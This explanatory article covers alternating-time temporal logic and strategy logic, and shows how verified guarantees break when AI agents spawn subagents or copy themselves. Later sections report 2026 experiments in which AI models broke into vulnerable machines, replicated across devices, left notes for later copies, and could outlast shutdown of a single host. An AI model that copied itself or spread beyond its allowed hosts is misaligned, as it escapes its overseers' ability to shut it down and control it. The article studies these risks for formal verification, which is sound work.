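# Fixed player sets in alternating-time and strategy logics, and agents that copy themselves or create subagents

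## Concurrent game structures, ATL and strategy logic

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) and strategy logic are formal languages for stating what the participants in a shared system can bring about, alone or in groups, whatever the other participants do. Computer scientists use them mainly for model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. For both logics, the model is a game on a graph, with a finite list of players that stays the same for the whole game. An AI agent that copies itself or creates subagents during a run adds actors that are not on the list, so a proof about the listed players may no longer hold for the system.

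Both logics grew out of older temporal logics, which describe how a system can develop over time without distinguishing who steers it. Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) expresses properties of a single infinite run, for example that a grant eventually follows every request. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds the quantifiers "on some run" and "on every run". In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman pointed out that a component interacting with an environment raises a third kind of question, namely whether the component can ensure that a property holds whatever the environment does. One of their examples is a protocol that keeps the memory of several processors consistent, where no processor should ever permanently lose access to a memory cell. In CTL an engineer can require that at every point some run leads to a read and some run leads to a write, but this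 can be satisfied by runs on which all the processors cooperate. The stronger ATL requirement is that a processor can get its read and its write even if every other processor obstructs it.

### The concurrent game structure

A concurrent game structure is a state graph in which all players choose moves at once and the combination of moves fixes the next state. The definition of Alur and colleagues has six parts:

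- a natural number k ≥ 1 of players. The players are simply the numbers 1, …, k, and Σ stands for the set of all of them;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set Π of propositions, which are the basic facts that formulas can mention;
- a labelling function π, which gives for each state q the set π(q) of propositions true there;
- for each player a and each state q, a number dₐ(q) ≥ 1 of moves available to a in q;
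- a transition function δ. A move vector ⟨j₁, …, jₖ⟩ at q contains one available move for every player, and δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ) is the state that follows.

A run is an infinite sequence of states in which some move vector leads from each state to the next. When k = 1, the single player picks every successor, so the structure is an ordinary transition graph like those used for CTL.

Their first example has two processes. Process a (player 1) controls a Boolean variable x, and process b (player 2) controls a Boolean variable y. Each process may leave its variable false or change it to true, and a true variable stays true. The whole game fits in a small table, where the two digits in a state's name give the values of x and y.

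| State | Moves of player 1 | Moves of player 2 | Next state for each move vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| q00 | keep x, set x | keep y, set y | (keep, keep) → q00; (keep, set) → q01; (set, keep) → q10; (set, set) → q11 |
| q10 | keep x | keep y, set y | (keep, keep) → q10; (keep, set) → q11 |
| q01 | keep x, set x | keep y | (keep, keep) → q01; (set, keep) → q11 |
| q11 | keep x | keep y | (keep, keep) → q11 |

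Small changes to the table give different games. If process b may set y only when x is already true, player 2 loses the move "set y" in q00, so d₂(q00) drops from 2 to 1 and everything else stays the same. If b may also set y in the same step as a sets x, player 2 keeps both moves in q00, but the vector (keep, set) now leads back to q00, because trying to set y there has no effect unless a sets x at the same time. A modeller can thus limit a player by removing moves or changing their effects.

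The moves open to a player can differ from state to state, but the structure lists them all, for every player and every state, before the first move. Since dₐ(q) is never zero, a player with nothing to do still has one idle move, so every state includes all k players and δ always takes exactly k moves as input. Some later definitions simplify this by giving all players the same set of actions in all states. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, remark that a suitable mapping of actions recovers the general case, so the simplification does not reduce expressive power.

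### Strategies, outcomes and coalitions

A strategy for player a is a function fₐ that assigns to every finite history of states a move available to a in the last state of that history. The player has perfect information, meaning that it knows the full state at every step, and its choice may depend on the whole history. A coalition A is any subset of Σ. Let S contain one strategy for each member of A. The outcomes of S from a state q, written out(q, S), are all the runs from q on which the members of A follow S while the players in Σ \ A make any moves available to them.

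The formulas of ATL are built from propositions with "not", "or" and the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which always comes together with one temporal operator:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ("next") holds at q if A has a set S of strategies such that φ holds in the second state of every run in out(q, S);
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ ("always") holds if A has an S such that φ holds in every state of every such run;
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") holds if A has an S such that every such run reaches a state where φ₂ holds, and φ₁ holds in all the states before it.

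"Eventually" needs no clause of its own, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ true U φ.

In state q00 of the table, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X y is true because player 2 can set y. Without that move, the formula would be false. In the original game, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X (x = y) is false because player 1 may set x if player 2 keeps y, and may keep x if player 2 sets y. The same formula is true in the variant where setting y takes effect only together with setting x, because if player 2 plays "set y", the two variables agree in the next state whatever player 1 does.

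The dual operator ⟦A⟧ψ abbreviates ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ and means that A cannot avoid ψ. For instance, ⟦A⟧G φ is equivalent to ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F ¬φ, which means that the coalition cannot force a violation of φ. If A can enforce ψ, then the remaining players cannot avoid it, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ implies ⟦Σ \ A⟧ψ. The converse fails when players move at the same time. Laroussinie shows this with rock-paper-scissors in a 2010 survey of these logics. Neither player can guarantee a win in the next round or guarantee that the other will not win. The converse holds in turn-based games, where at most one player has a real choice in each state.

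The quantifier ⟨⟨Σ⟩⟩ means "on some run", because all the players together pick the run, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every run". ATL therefore contains CTL.

The set Σ \ A does not appear in an ATL formula. It comes from the model, and it matters. Laroussinie's survey has a neat example. Let A be a single player and consider

¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p′ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (p ∨ p′).

If A is the only player, this formula is unsatisfiable. A then chooses the next state alone, so if it can force a state where p or p′ holds, it can force one where p holds or force one where p′ holds. With a second player, the formula is easy to satisfy. A can narrow the next state to two options, one with only p and one with only p′, and the other player chooses between them. Whether the formula is satisfiable therefore depends on the set of players, even though the formula mentions only A.

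The more expressive logic ATL* drops the rule that each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ goes with exactly one temporal operator, so any LTL property may follow it. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F G ¬req ∨ G F grant) means that player a can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants occur infinitely often.

### Model checking by computing predecessors

To check an ATL formula, an algorithm computes the set of states where each subformula holds, starting with the smallest. Nearly all of this computation consists of one operation, Pre(A, ρ), which gives the states from which a coalition A can force the next state to lie in a set of states ρ. A state q belongs to Pre(A, ρ) if the members of A have a joint choice of moves such that δ leads from q into ρ whatever moves the other players make.

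That directly gives the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ holds. For "until", the algorithm starts with the states where φ₂ holds and keeps adding states of Pre(A, ·) where φ₁ holds, until there are no new ones to add. For "always", it starts with the states where φ holds and keeps removing those from which A cannot force the game to stay in the set.

Readers can follow this by hand in Alur and colleagues' four-state model of a railway crossing, where player 1 is the train and player 2 is the gate controller.

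- In q₀ the train is outside. It may stay in q₀ or request entry, which leads to q₁.
- In q₁ the controller may grant the request (to q₂), deny it (to q₀) or delay it (stay in q₁).
- In q₂ the train has its grant and may enter (to q₃) or give the grant up (to q₀).
- In q₃ the train is in the gate. The controller may keep the gate closed (stay in q₃) or reopen it to new requests (to q₀).

The formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate holds in the states from which the train can make sure that it eventually enters the gate. The computation of this set starts with {q₃} and adds q₂, because from there the train can enter on its own. It doesn't add q₁, where the controller decides and can deny the request, or q₀, from which the train can reach only q₀ and q₁. The formula therefore holds only in q₂ and q₃. For the coalition of train and controller, the set grows from {q₃} to {q₂, q₃}, then {q₁, q₂, q₃}, then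 all four states.

The formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out_of_gate means that the controller can keep the train out forever. The computation starts with {q₀, q₁, q₂}. State q₂ is removed because the train can enter from there without asking again. States q₀ and q₁ remain because both of the train's options in q₀ stay within the pair, and in q₁ the controller can deny the request. The set {q₀, q₁} no longer changes, so these are the states where the formula holds. An outer formula can use this set like a proposition. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out_of_gate ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out_of_gate) requires that the controller can keep the train out whenever it is outside without a grant. The implication holds in all four states, so the whole formula does too.

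The controller's winning strategy here is "in q₁, deny". This strategy is memoryless, meaning that it depends on the current state and not on the path that led there. Under perfect information, if a coalition has any strategies that make an ATL formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ true, it also has memoryless ones. This does not hold for ATL*. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F p₁ ∧ F p₂) requires visiting a state with p₁ and a state with p₂, and a player may have to choose different moves on different visits to the same state to achieve both.

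### Strategy logic

Formulas in ATL and ATL* cannot name strategies. Each new ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ quantifies over new strategies and discards earlier ones, so some ordinary requirements cannot be expressed. Laroussinie gives the example of a server S with n clients, where the server should have one strategy under which each client can get any request it makes granted. Writing ⟨⟨client i⟩⟩F grantᵢ inside ⟨⟨S⟩⟩ fails because the inner operator discards the server's strategy, so the client would have to succeed against every possible server behavior. Writing ⟨⟨S, client i⟩⟩ on the inside lets the server choose a new strategy for each client. Putting the server and all the clients into one coalition assumes that the clients cooperate, which is not part of the requirement.

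Strategy logic treats strategies as objects that variables can stand for. It has two origins. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic* (2007), introduced it for turn-based games with two players. There ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ψ becomes ∃x ∀y ψ(x, y): player 1 has a strategy x such that for every strategy y of player 2, the run that x and y produce satisfies ψ. Since variables keep their values, one can also write

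∃x (∃y₁ (G p)(x, y₁) ∧ ∃y₂ (G q)(x, y₂)).

Here player 1 has a single strategy under which player 2 can keep p true forever with one strategy or q true forever with another. No ATL* formula expresses this. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G p ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G q is too weak, because player 1 could use a different strategy for each conjunct, and ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G (p ∧ q) is too strong.

The second origin is the version for any finite number of players who move at once, which Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, set out in full after a first paper in 2010. They extend LTL with the quantifiers "there is a strategy x" and "for all strategies x" and with bindings. A binding (a, x) assigns the strategy x to the player a. (They write the quantifiers with double brackets; ∃x and ∀x avoid confusion with coalitions.) In a game with players α, β and γ, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩G ¬fail becomes

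∃x ∃y ∀z (α, x)(β, y)(γ, z) G ¬fail.

Replacing (β, y) with (β, x) requires α and β to follow the same strategy, which the 2007 logic cannot express.

The semantics uses assignments, which map variables and players to strategies. Once every player has a strategy, the move at each step is fixed, so there is exactly one run from a given state. If even one player has no strategy, no run is determined and a temporal operator can't be evaluated. Mogavero and colleagues build this requirement into the syntax. Every temporal operator makes all the players "free", and a formula is a sentence only when bindings cover all of them. With α, β and γ in the game, ∃x ∃y (α, x)(β, y) F p is not a sentence, since γ lacks a binding. A strategy logic sentence about runs must therefore bind every player by name, whereas an ATL formula lists only the members of a coalition and the model supplies the other players.

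The standard illustration is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Let players α₁, …, αₙ have goals ψ₁, …, ψₙ, each an LTL formula that a run either meets or misses. An equilibrium exists if

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (α₁, x₁) … (αₙ, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ ((∃y (αᵢ, y) ψᵢ) → ψᵢ).

The inner part rebinds αᵢ to some other strategy y while the other players keep theirs. If αᵢ could reach its goal that way, it must already do so under xᵢ. The formula contains a variable, a binding and a conjunct for each player, so a game with one more player needs a different formula.

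In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) say that the logic was originally motivated by the wish to express Nash equilibria, which they say ATL and ATL* cannot express. Their 2007 paper qualifies this, since it shows that an ATL* formula can state that an equilibrium exists in a turn-based game with two players. For example, an equilibrium in which both players miss their goals, ψ₁ and ψ₂, exists exactly where ⟨⟨1⟩⟩¬ψ₂ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩¬ψ₁ holds, meaning that player 1 can enforce ¬ψ₂ and player 2 can enforce ¬ψ₁. For concurrent games with n players, Mogavero and colleagues present the equilibrium formula as one that neither ATL* nor the 2007 logic can express.

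All these strategies are deterministic, which is a restriction when players move simultaneously. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player whose moves are predictable can be beaten every time. But allowing random choices makes basic questions about equilibria in concurrent games undecidable, as noted in the 2026 retrospective.

### What model checking costs

Alur and colleagues prove that ATL model checking takes time O(m · ℓ) for a structure with m transitions and a formula of length ℓ. This bound is linear in both, but it assumes a transition table already written out in full, and each added player multiplies the size of that table. The table has an entry for every move vector, which is a combination of one move per player. With two moves each, ten players give 1,024 entries per state and thirty players give more than a billion. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness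 and Complexity of ATL*, therefore also studied structures that encode the transitions compactly, as a list of if-then-else tests on the players' moves. On these structures, ATL model checking is complete for the class Δ₃ᵖ, which lies above NP under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

Model checking for ATL* is complete for doubly exponential time, though for formulas of bounded size it remains polynomial in the size of the structure. Mogavero and colleagues show that model checking for strategy logic is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. The height of the tower grows with the number of alternations between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies" in the formula. The time is again polynomial in the size of the model. They also isolate a fragment, one-goal strategy logic, in which each temporal goal has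 its own quantifiers and a binding for every player. This fragment is strictly more expressive than ATL*, but its model checking is also complete for doubly exponential time.

These results all assume perfect information. Under partial information, each player observes only some of the propositions, and its strategy must choose the same move after any two histories that look the same to it. Alur and colleagues prove that ATL model checking then becomes undecidable, even for turn-based games and a goal as simple as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p. The undecidability comes from players cooperating while observing different things. If every coalition in the formula has just one member, the problem is decidable and EXPTIME-complete.

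The undecidability result depends on players having memory. If players are restricted to memoryless strategies, a finite structure has only finitely many strategies, so an algorithm can try them all. With memory, the undecidability carries over to strategy logic. Chatterjee and colleagues note in their retrospective that researchers have regained decidability for games with hierarchical information.

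## How AI agents create subagents and copy themselves

An AI agent built on a language model is a program that calls the model repeatedly. At each step the program sends the model the context, a text containing the task, the instructions and the results so far. The model returns the next action, such as a command to list the files in a directory. The program runs the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, do not change during a run, so whatever the agent has found out since the start is in its context or in files it has saved.

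Starting another agent can be one of these actions. The agent calls a tool with a description of a task, and the program starts a second instance of a model with its own context, a set of tools and usually a limit on time or steps. This new instance is called a subagent, and the program returns its result to the first agent at the end. Spawning means creating a subagent during a run. A subagent's task, memory and permissions may differ from its creator's. Copying means that an agent creates a second running instance of itself. Both spawning and copying add a decision-maker to a system that is already running.

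### Subagents that create subagents

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FirmHive, a system that searches for security flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. A single firmware image may contain hundreds or thousands of files, and finding one flaw can mean following a trail from a directory to a configuration entry, then a script, then a function inside a program. Nobody knows in advance how many files an analysis must open or how long the trail will be.

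This uncertainty causes trouble for simpler designs. A single agent forgets early findings as the work goes on. Several independent agents can examine more, but the developer fixes their number and roles beforehand. Other systems have an orchestrator, a central agent that starts subagents as it needs them, but the whole analysis must pass through its limited context. FirmHive lets every agent delegate, including agents created by other agents, and has no orchestrator. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own framework for this because they thought existing toolkits such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI supported delegation only along paths that a developer had programmed.

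To delegate, the parent agent only has to write a structured subtask, call the function delegate(subtask) and wait for the result. It doesn't need information about how the subagent did the work. The subagent is a new model instance with a clean context for its assignment.

Each task in FirmHive pairs an object, such as a directory, with a goal for the analysis. The agent inspects the object, picks out the parts that seem relevant and sets a goal for each. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the analysis of a router image moves from the directory /www to /www/cgi_bin, then to the file apply.cgi, and then from function to function inside that file. FirmHive has separate types of agent for directories, files and functions, so an analysis like this can become a chain of parent and child agents, with side branches wherever an agent picks out more than one object. The number of branches depends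 on what the model decides after inspecting each object.

FirmHive also limits the depth and branching of the tree. If each agent may have at most b children and the tree may go d levels below the root, it can hold at most 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents. Five children and three levels, for example, would allow 156. A designer can state this maximum before the run, but not the number of agents that will exist. That number seems fairly stable for a given job, since Zhang and colleagues report very similar counts in repeated runs. It varies with the firmware and the task, as they intended.

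An agent stops when it finishes its task, runs out of steps or time, or fails in a way it can't recover from. When the root agent stops, the whole tree stops. Agents exchange messages only with their parent and children, but they publish findings in a shared store that agents on other branches can query.

Compared with the simpler agent designs, FirmHive took about 16 times as many reasoning steps, inspected 2.3 times as many files and raised 5.6 times as many alerts per firmware image. It found 1,802 vulnerabilities, about 1.5 times as many as the best existing security tools, with a precision of 71%. The shared store may account for part of the gain. Still, developers have reason to want a system with no fixed number of agents, because it finds more vulnerabilities in this kind of work.

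### Copying and Anthropic's replication tests

A full copy of an agent needs the model's weights and the scaffolding, which is the program around the model. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* discusses an experiment in which an AI system replicated both. *Personality Self-Replicators* deals with agents that avoid copying the very large weight files by copying only the small text files that define them. Such a copy has the original's instructions and can run on a model that someone else hosts.

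In May 2026, Palisade Research, a US research group, reported that AI models had broken into deliberately vulnerable computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack more computers, according to Euronews (2026).

Anthropic studied a slower kind of replication in its report "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter" (October 12, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models have to run in data centers, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Open-weight models are harder to contain because anyone can download them, and the small ones may fit on cheap household devices. The researchers asked whether these small models could install themselves on such devices and spread from one to the next without human help.

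Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes how the researchers tested the parts of this process separately. One part is to set up an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests to it. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, did this on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small Nvidia boards to data-center chips. The researchers also ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, on Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory, so they split the model across 15 of them, which produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

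The main test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed an agent on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. To simplify the task, they let anyone on the network access the machines without a login, so the test did not measure whether the agent could get past real security controls. They also let the model that directed the spread run on a separate server. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

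GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the process, as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also reports. The Reuters report in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" completed the full process, so the stronger ones were presumably closed models. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence, and they didn't make good use of the option to ask a larger model for help. The others completed the sequence only when GLM-5.2 directed the work.

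However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself to the eight machines, because it takes up more than a terabyte and the emulated devices could not hold it. Instead, it installed Llama 3.1 8B on each of them, a model with about one ninetieth as many parameters. The trials are therefore closer to spawning than to copying. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, raised a similar objection in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He called the term self-replication "somewhat of a misnomer" because a classic worm puts an exact copy of its code on the next machine. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small coordination tool on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

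Nolan quotes harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, who objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that access to the machines was deliberately open. These are good reasons to doubt that small AI models will soon spread across defended networks without being told to. They matter less for game models, where the question is how adding agents affects a proof. That question already arises in ordinary use, when agents create subagents without any break-in.

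Replication of this kind would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host, and Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware points out that conventional malware can start working within seconds. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If the number doubled every three days, one device would become about a thousand in a month.

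The researchers projected from past progress that a model with about 30 billion parameters could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

Another Anthropic experiment shows that copies of a model can perform differently. Small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and the success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes.

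### Features that a formal model must represent

Copying and spawning both add an agent, but they differ in what the new agent receives and what it still has in common with its creator. The table compares a FirmHive subagent with an idealized full copy that an agent makes of itself on a machine outside its developer's control.

| Feature | FirmHive subagent | Full copy on another machine |
|---|---|---|
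| Identity | new agent with a known parent | new agent, at first identical to the original |
| Goal | new subtask from the parent | same goal as the original |
| Permissions | limited to its own task; may delegate further | same abilities, plus whatever access the new machine gives |
| Observations | clean context, plus the shared store | same memory at the start, different inputs afterwards |
| Lifetime | ends with its task or budget, at the latest with the root | independent of the original |
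| Supervising program | the framework creates every subagent | none |

Agents have to be identified first, because the other features belong to them. An agent that appears during the run has no number among the players 1, …, k of a concurrent game structure, so δ has no argument for its moves. Counting machines doesn't identify the agents either. The 15 TV boxes jointly ran one instance of Gemma, which is at most one decision-maker, and a single server can run many agents at once, each with its own context.

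A modeler expresses goals in the formula and through the choice of coalition, not in the structure. For each new agent, the modeler has to decide whether it belongs to the coalition A or to the other players. A subagent that faithfully carries out the subtask its parent assigned could belong to A, but it starts with a clean context and knows the parent's wider aim only as far as the subtask conveys it. A full copy starts with the same goal as the original, but it may no longer act as the original would if its memory or instructions later change.

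An agent with reduced permissions has fewer moves, that is, a smaller dₐ(q). The permission to create further agents determines whether the system can grow beyond one generation. FirmHive passes this permission on to every child. If a system with a single orchestrator withheld it from every child, the tree would have only one level below the root.

Two copies of an agent apply the same weights to different contexts and may soon do different things. Strategy logic could represent their shared program by binding two players to the same strategy variable, but under perfect information both players would see the same history and choose the same move at every step. A realistic model therefore needs partial information, under which ATL model checking is undecidable for cooperating players with memory.

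In FirmHive, stopping the root also stops all its descendants. With self-copying models, however, Euronews reports that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. A formal model used to specify shutdown must therefore record which agents are still running and whether any of them depends on another to keep running.

The last feature is whether a supervising program controls the creation of agents. FirmHive's framework handles every call to delegate, so it can keep the tree within set limits, and a modeler can describe its rules as part of δ. When a copy starts another copy on someone else's machine, no such program supervises the process, so the model must allow for creation that nobody approves. Anthropic's trials do not fully test that case if, as Kurtzer says, the researchers' own software launched the AI programs.

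## How a verified specification fails when players multiply

A specification can fail when agents multiply during a run, even if its proof was correct. ATL and strategy logic refer to the list of players in different ways, so an added player affects their formulas differently.

### Where the list enters the definition of truth

The truth of a formula depends on the list of players because the list determines how many arguments the transition function δ takes, who can join a coalition A, who opposes it (Σ \ A), and which players must be bound to strategies in strategy logic.

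In *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013) revised modular interpreted systems, a format for describing a multi-agent system one agent at a time. In the original format, the functions describing how agents influence one another took one argument per agent, so each agent's description depended on how many agents there were. They replaced these arguments with multisets, which record only how many signals of each kind arrive.

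They also proposed measuring openness by the number of changes a modeler has to make when one more agent joins. Their test case is the dining cryptographers protocol, which lets n diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without learning who. If every pair of diners uses its own channel, adding a diner takes 10n + 54 changes. If the diners broadcast, it takes 54 changes for any n. In a version where diners have no identifiers and find their own neighbors, it takes no changes.

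Even in this last version, no diner can arrive during a run. Jamroga and colleagues define which ATL formulas are true by converting the description into a game structure with agents 1, …, k, and k is constant from then on. Openness in their sense makes the model with k + 1 agents easy to build, but the engineer still has to repeat the verification for that model.

### Adding a player to an ATL formula

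Alur and colleagues define ATL relative to a set Σ of players and interpret its formulas on structures with the same players. Since any subset of Σ can be a coalition, a formula about players 1 and 2 is still well formed when player 3 is added, but its truth value may change.

Their railway crossing shows how this can happen. One requirement is that whenever the train is outside, the train and the gate controller can together get it into the gate:

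⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out_of_gate → ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩F in_gate).

With only these two players, ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩ means "on some run", so the formula is equivalent to a CTL formula. Alur and colleagues point out that this equivalence can fail with more players. Suppose a maintenance crew becomes player 3 and can keep the train in q₂ by blocking the track. The CTL formula remains true because the crew leaves the track open on some run, but the ATL formula becomes false because the crew may block the track forever.

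A new player makes no difference if it has exactly one move in every state, because it never chooses anything. Goranko and Shkatov (2008) use such dummy players in *Tableau-based decision procedures for logics of strategic ability in multiagent systems*. They also prove that one player can replace all the players that a formula does not mention. In each state, the replacement has one move for every combination of moves of the players it stands for. Three players with two moves each, for example, become one player with eight moves, and the formula keeps its truth value in every state. *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* (2013) has a similar result for a version of ATL in which players keep strategies they adopted earlier. The number of unnamed players therefore matters only if it changes which next states they can bring about together.

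A formula's form determines whether stronger opposition can change its truth value. For example, if a new opponent has a neutral move under which the game continues as before, adding it can change ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p, where p is a proposition, from true to false but not from false to true. This is because A's opponents can still produce every run they could produce before, and perhaps others. Kacprzak, Niewiadomski and Penczek (2020) prove a related result in *SAT-Based ATL Satisfiability Checking* for a restricted class of models with a fixed number of agents. In these models, simple formulas of this kind stay true if an opponent loses a transition or a coalition member gains one.

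Negation reverses the direction, so Laroussinie's formula with p and p′ can become true when a second player joins. Kacprzak and colleagues show that no such rule holds in either direction for ATL formulas in general.

### Adding a player to a strategy logic sentence

Mogavero and colleagues describe two processes, P₁ and P₂, that share a resource. A process that requests the free resource alone gets it at once. If both request it, or if one requests it while the other holds it, a scheduler S decides. The scheduler is fair if every request eventually leads to a grant:

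∃y ∀x₁ ∀x₂ (S, y)(P₁, x₁)(P₂, x₂) G((r₁ → F g₁) ∧ (r₂ → F g₂)).

The sentence is true in their model. In each conflict, the scheduler can give the resource to the process that did not have it last.

If a third process P₃ joins the game, this formula is no longer a sentence, because it doesn't bind P₃ to a strategy. Without a strategy for P₃, the other players' strategies don't determine a unique run, so the formula is neither true nor false. The engineer has to add ∀x₃ and (P₃, x₃) to give it a truth value. If the scheduler should be fair to P₃, the engineer also has to add the condition r₃ → F g₃.

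The corresponding ATL* formula, ⟨⟨S⟩⟩G((r₁ → F g₁) ∧ (r₂ → F g₂)), needs no new binding, because P₃ automatically counts as an opponent. It still needs the extra condition, but this isn't apparent from its syntax. Strategy logic is somewhat safer because a model checker would have to reject the old sentence, but only if someone has added the new process to the model.

Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, relax the requirement that every player must have a strategy. In their branching-time version of the logic, strategies for some of the players determine a set of runs, and the quantifiers E and A mean "on some of these runs" and "on all of these runs". The fairness requirement becomes

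∃y (S, y) A G((r₁ → F g₁) ∧ (r₂ → F g₂)),

with no bindings for the processes. Free agents and complete assignments are then no longer needed as notions, as *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) points out. The change adds no expressive power, since Knight and Maubert can translate each version into the other. But the translation back into ordinary strategy logic must supply a quantifier and a binding for every player without a strategy, so its result depends on the list.

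*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of partial binding to treat ATL and strategy logic in one framework. Players without a binding are unrestricted, like the opponents in ATL, but the set of agents is still a fixed part of the model. When a player joins, a strategy logic sentence with partial binding therefore stays well formed but may change in truth value, just like an ATL formula.

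### A scheduler and workers that multiply

The following example does not come from the literature. A scheduler, player s, receives jobs. At each step it either serves, handling up to eight jobs submitted in that step, or pauses, handling none. If more jobs arrive in a step than it handles, the system enters the state "overflow" and stays there.

In the first model the only other player is a worker w, which either submits one job or skips the step. Apart from overflow there is one state, "ok", with four move vectors:

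| Scheduler | Worker | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| serve | submit | ok |
| serve | skip | ok |
| pause | submit | overflow |
| pause | skip | ok |

The specification ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬overflow means that the scheduler can prevent overflow forever. The algorithm starts with the set {ok}. If the scheduler serves, the next state is ok again, so the set does not shrink and the formula is true in ok. The stronger formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬overflow is false, because a scheduler that pauses may miss a job. The safety margin looks large, since the scheduler can handle eight jobs per step and never gets more than one.

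Suppose, however, that the worker creates another worker whenever it skips a step. The modeler recorded creating a worker as skipping because it submits no job. In the real system, every worker either submits one job or creates one worker at each step, and a new worker acts from the next step on. If c of n workers create new ones, n − c jobs arrive and the next step has n + c workers. The table shows the fastest possible growth.

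| Step | Workers at the start | Jobs if all submit | Workers afterwards if all create |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | – |

If all workers create, there are 8 after three steps and 16 after four. If all 16 submit in the fifth step, the scheduler can handle only half the jobs, and the system overflows.

To write this as a concurrent game structure, the modeler must list enough players from the start. The scheduler and workers w₁, …, w₁₆ are enough for the first five steps. A worker that does not exist yet has only an idle move, and once all 16 exist, attempts to create more have no effect. The initial state still has 4 move vectors, but the state with 16 active workers has 2¹⁷, or 131,072.

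The formula ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬overflow still parses in the enlarged model, and the usual algorithm shows that it is false. Apart from overflow, a state is now just the number of active workers. The algorithm starts with all the states from 1 to 16 and repeatedly removes those from which the scheduler cannot force the game to stay in the set:

1. It removes 9 to 16, because nine or more workers can all submit.
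2. It removes 5 to 8, because these workers can create enough others to reach at least nine.
3. It removes 3 and 4, from which the workers can reach at least five.
4. It removes 2, from which they can reach three or four.
5. It removes 1, from which they can reach two.

No states are left, so the scheduler cannot guarantee safety even from the start. Slower growth only delays the failure. If w₁ creates at every step while all its children submit, there are still nine workers at the start of the ninth step. The guarantee would hold again if the system never allowed more than eight workers.

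In strategy logic, the specification for the first model is ∃y ∀x (s, y)(w, x) G ¬overflow. If we replace w with w₁ for the enlarged model, the specification still doesn't bind w₂, …, w₁₆, so it has no truth value there. The engineer would have to add 15 quantifiers and 15 bindings to learn that the specification has failed.

### What a worker and its descendants can do together

Engineers may also want to know that the worker cannot cause an overflow. In ATL this claim is ¬⟨⟨w₁⟩⟩F overflow. It is true in the first model, where w₁ is the only worker, because the scheduler can serve at every step.

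The claim is also true in the enlarged model, where the opponents of w₁ are the scheduler and w₂, …, w₁₆. They can prevent an overflow if every existing worker other than w₁ chooses "create" at every step, even after creation no longer has any effect. At most one job then arrives per step, from w₁, and the scheduler serves it. The claim stays true only because ATL counts w₁'s own descendants among its opponents.

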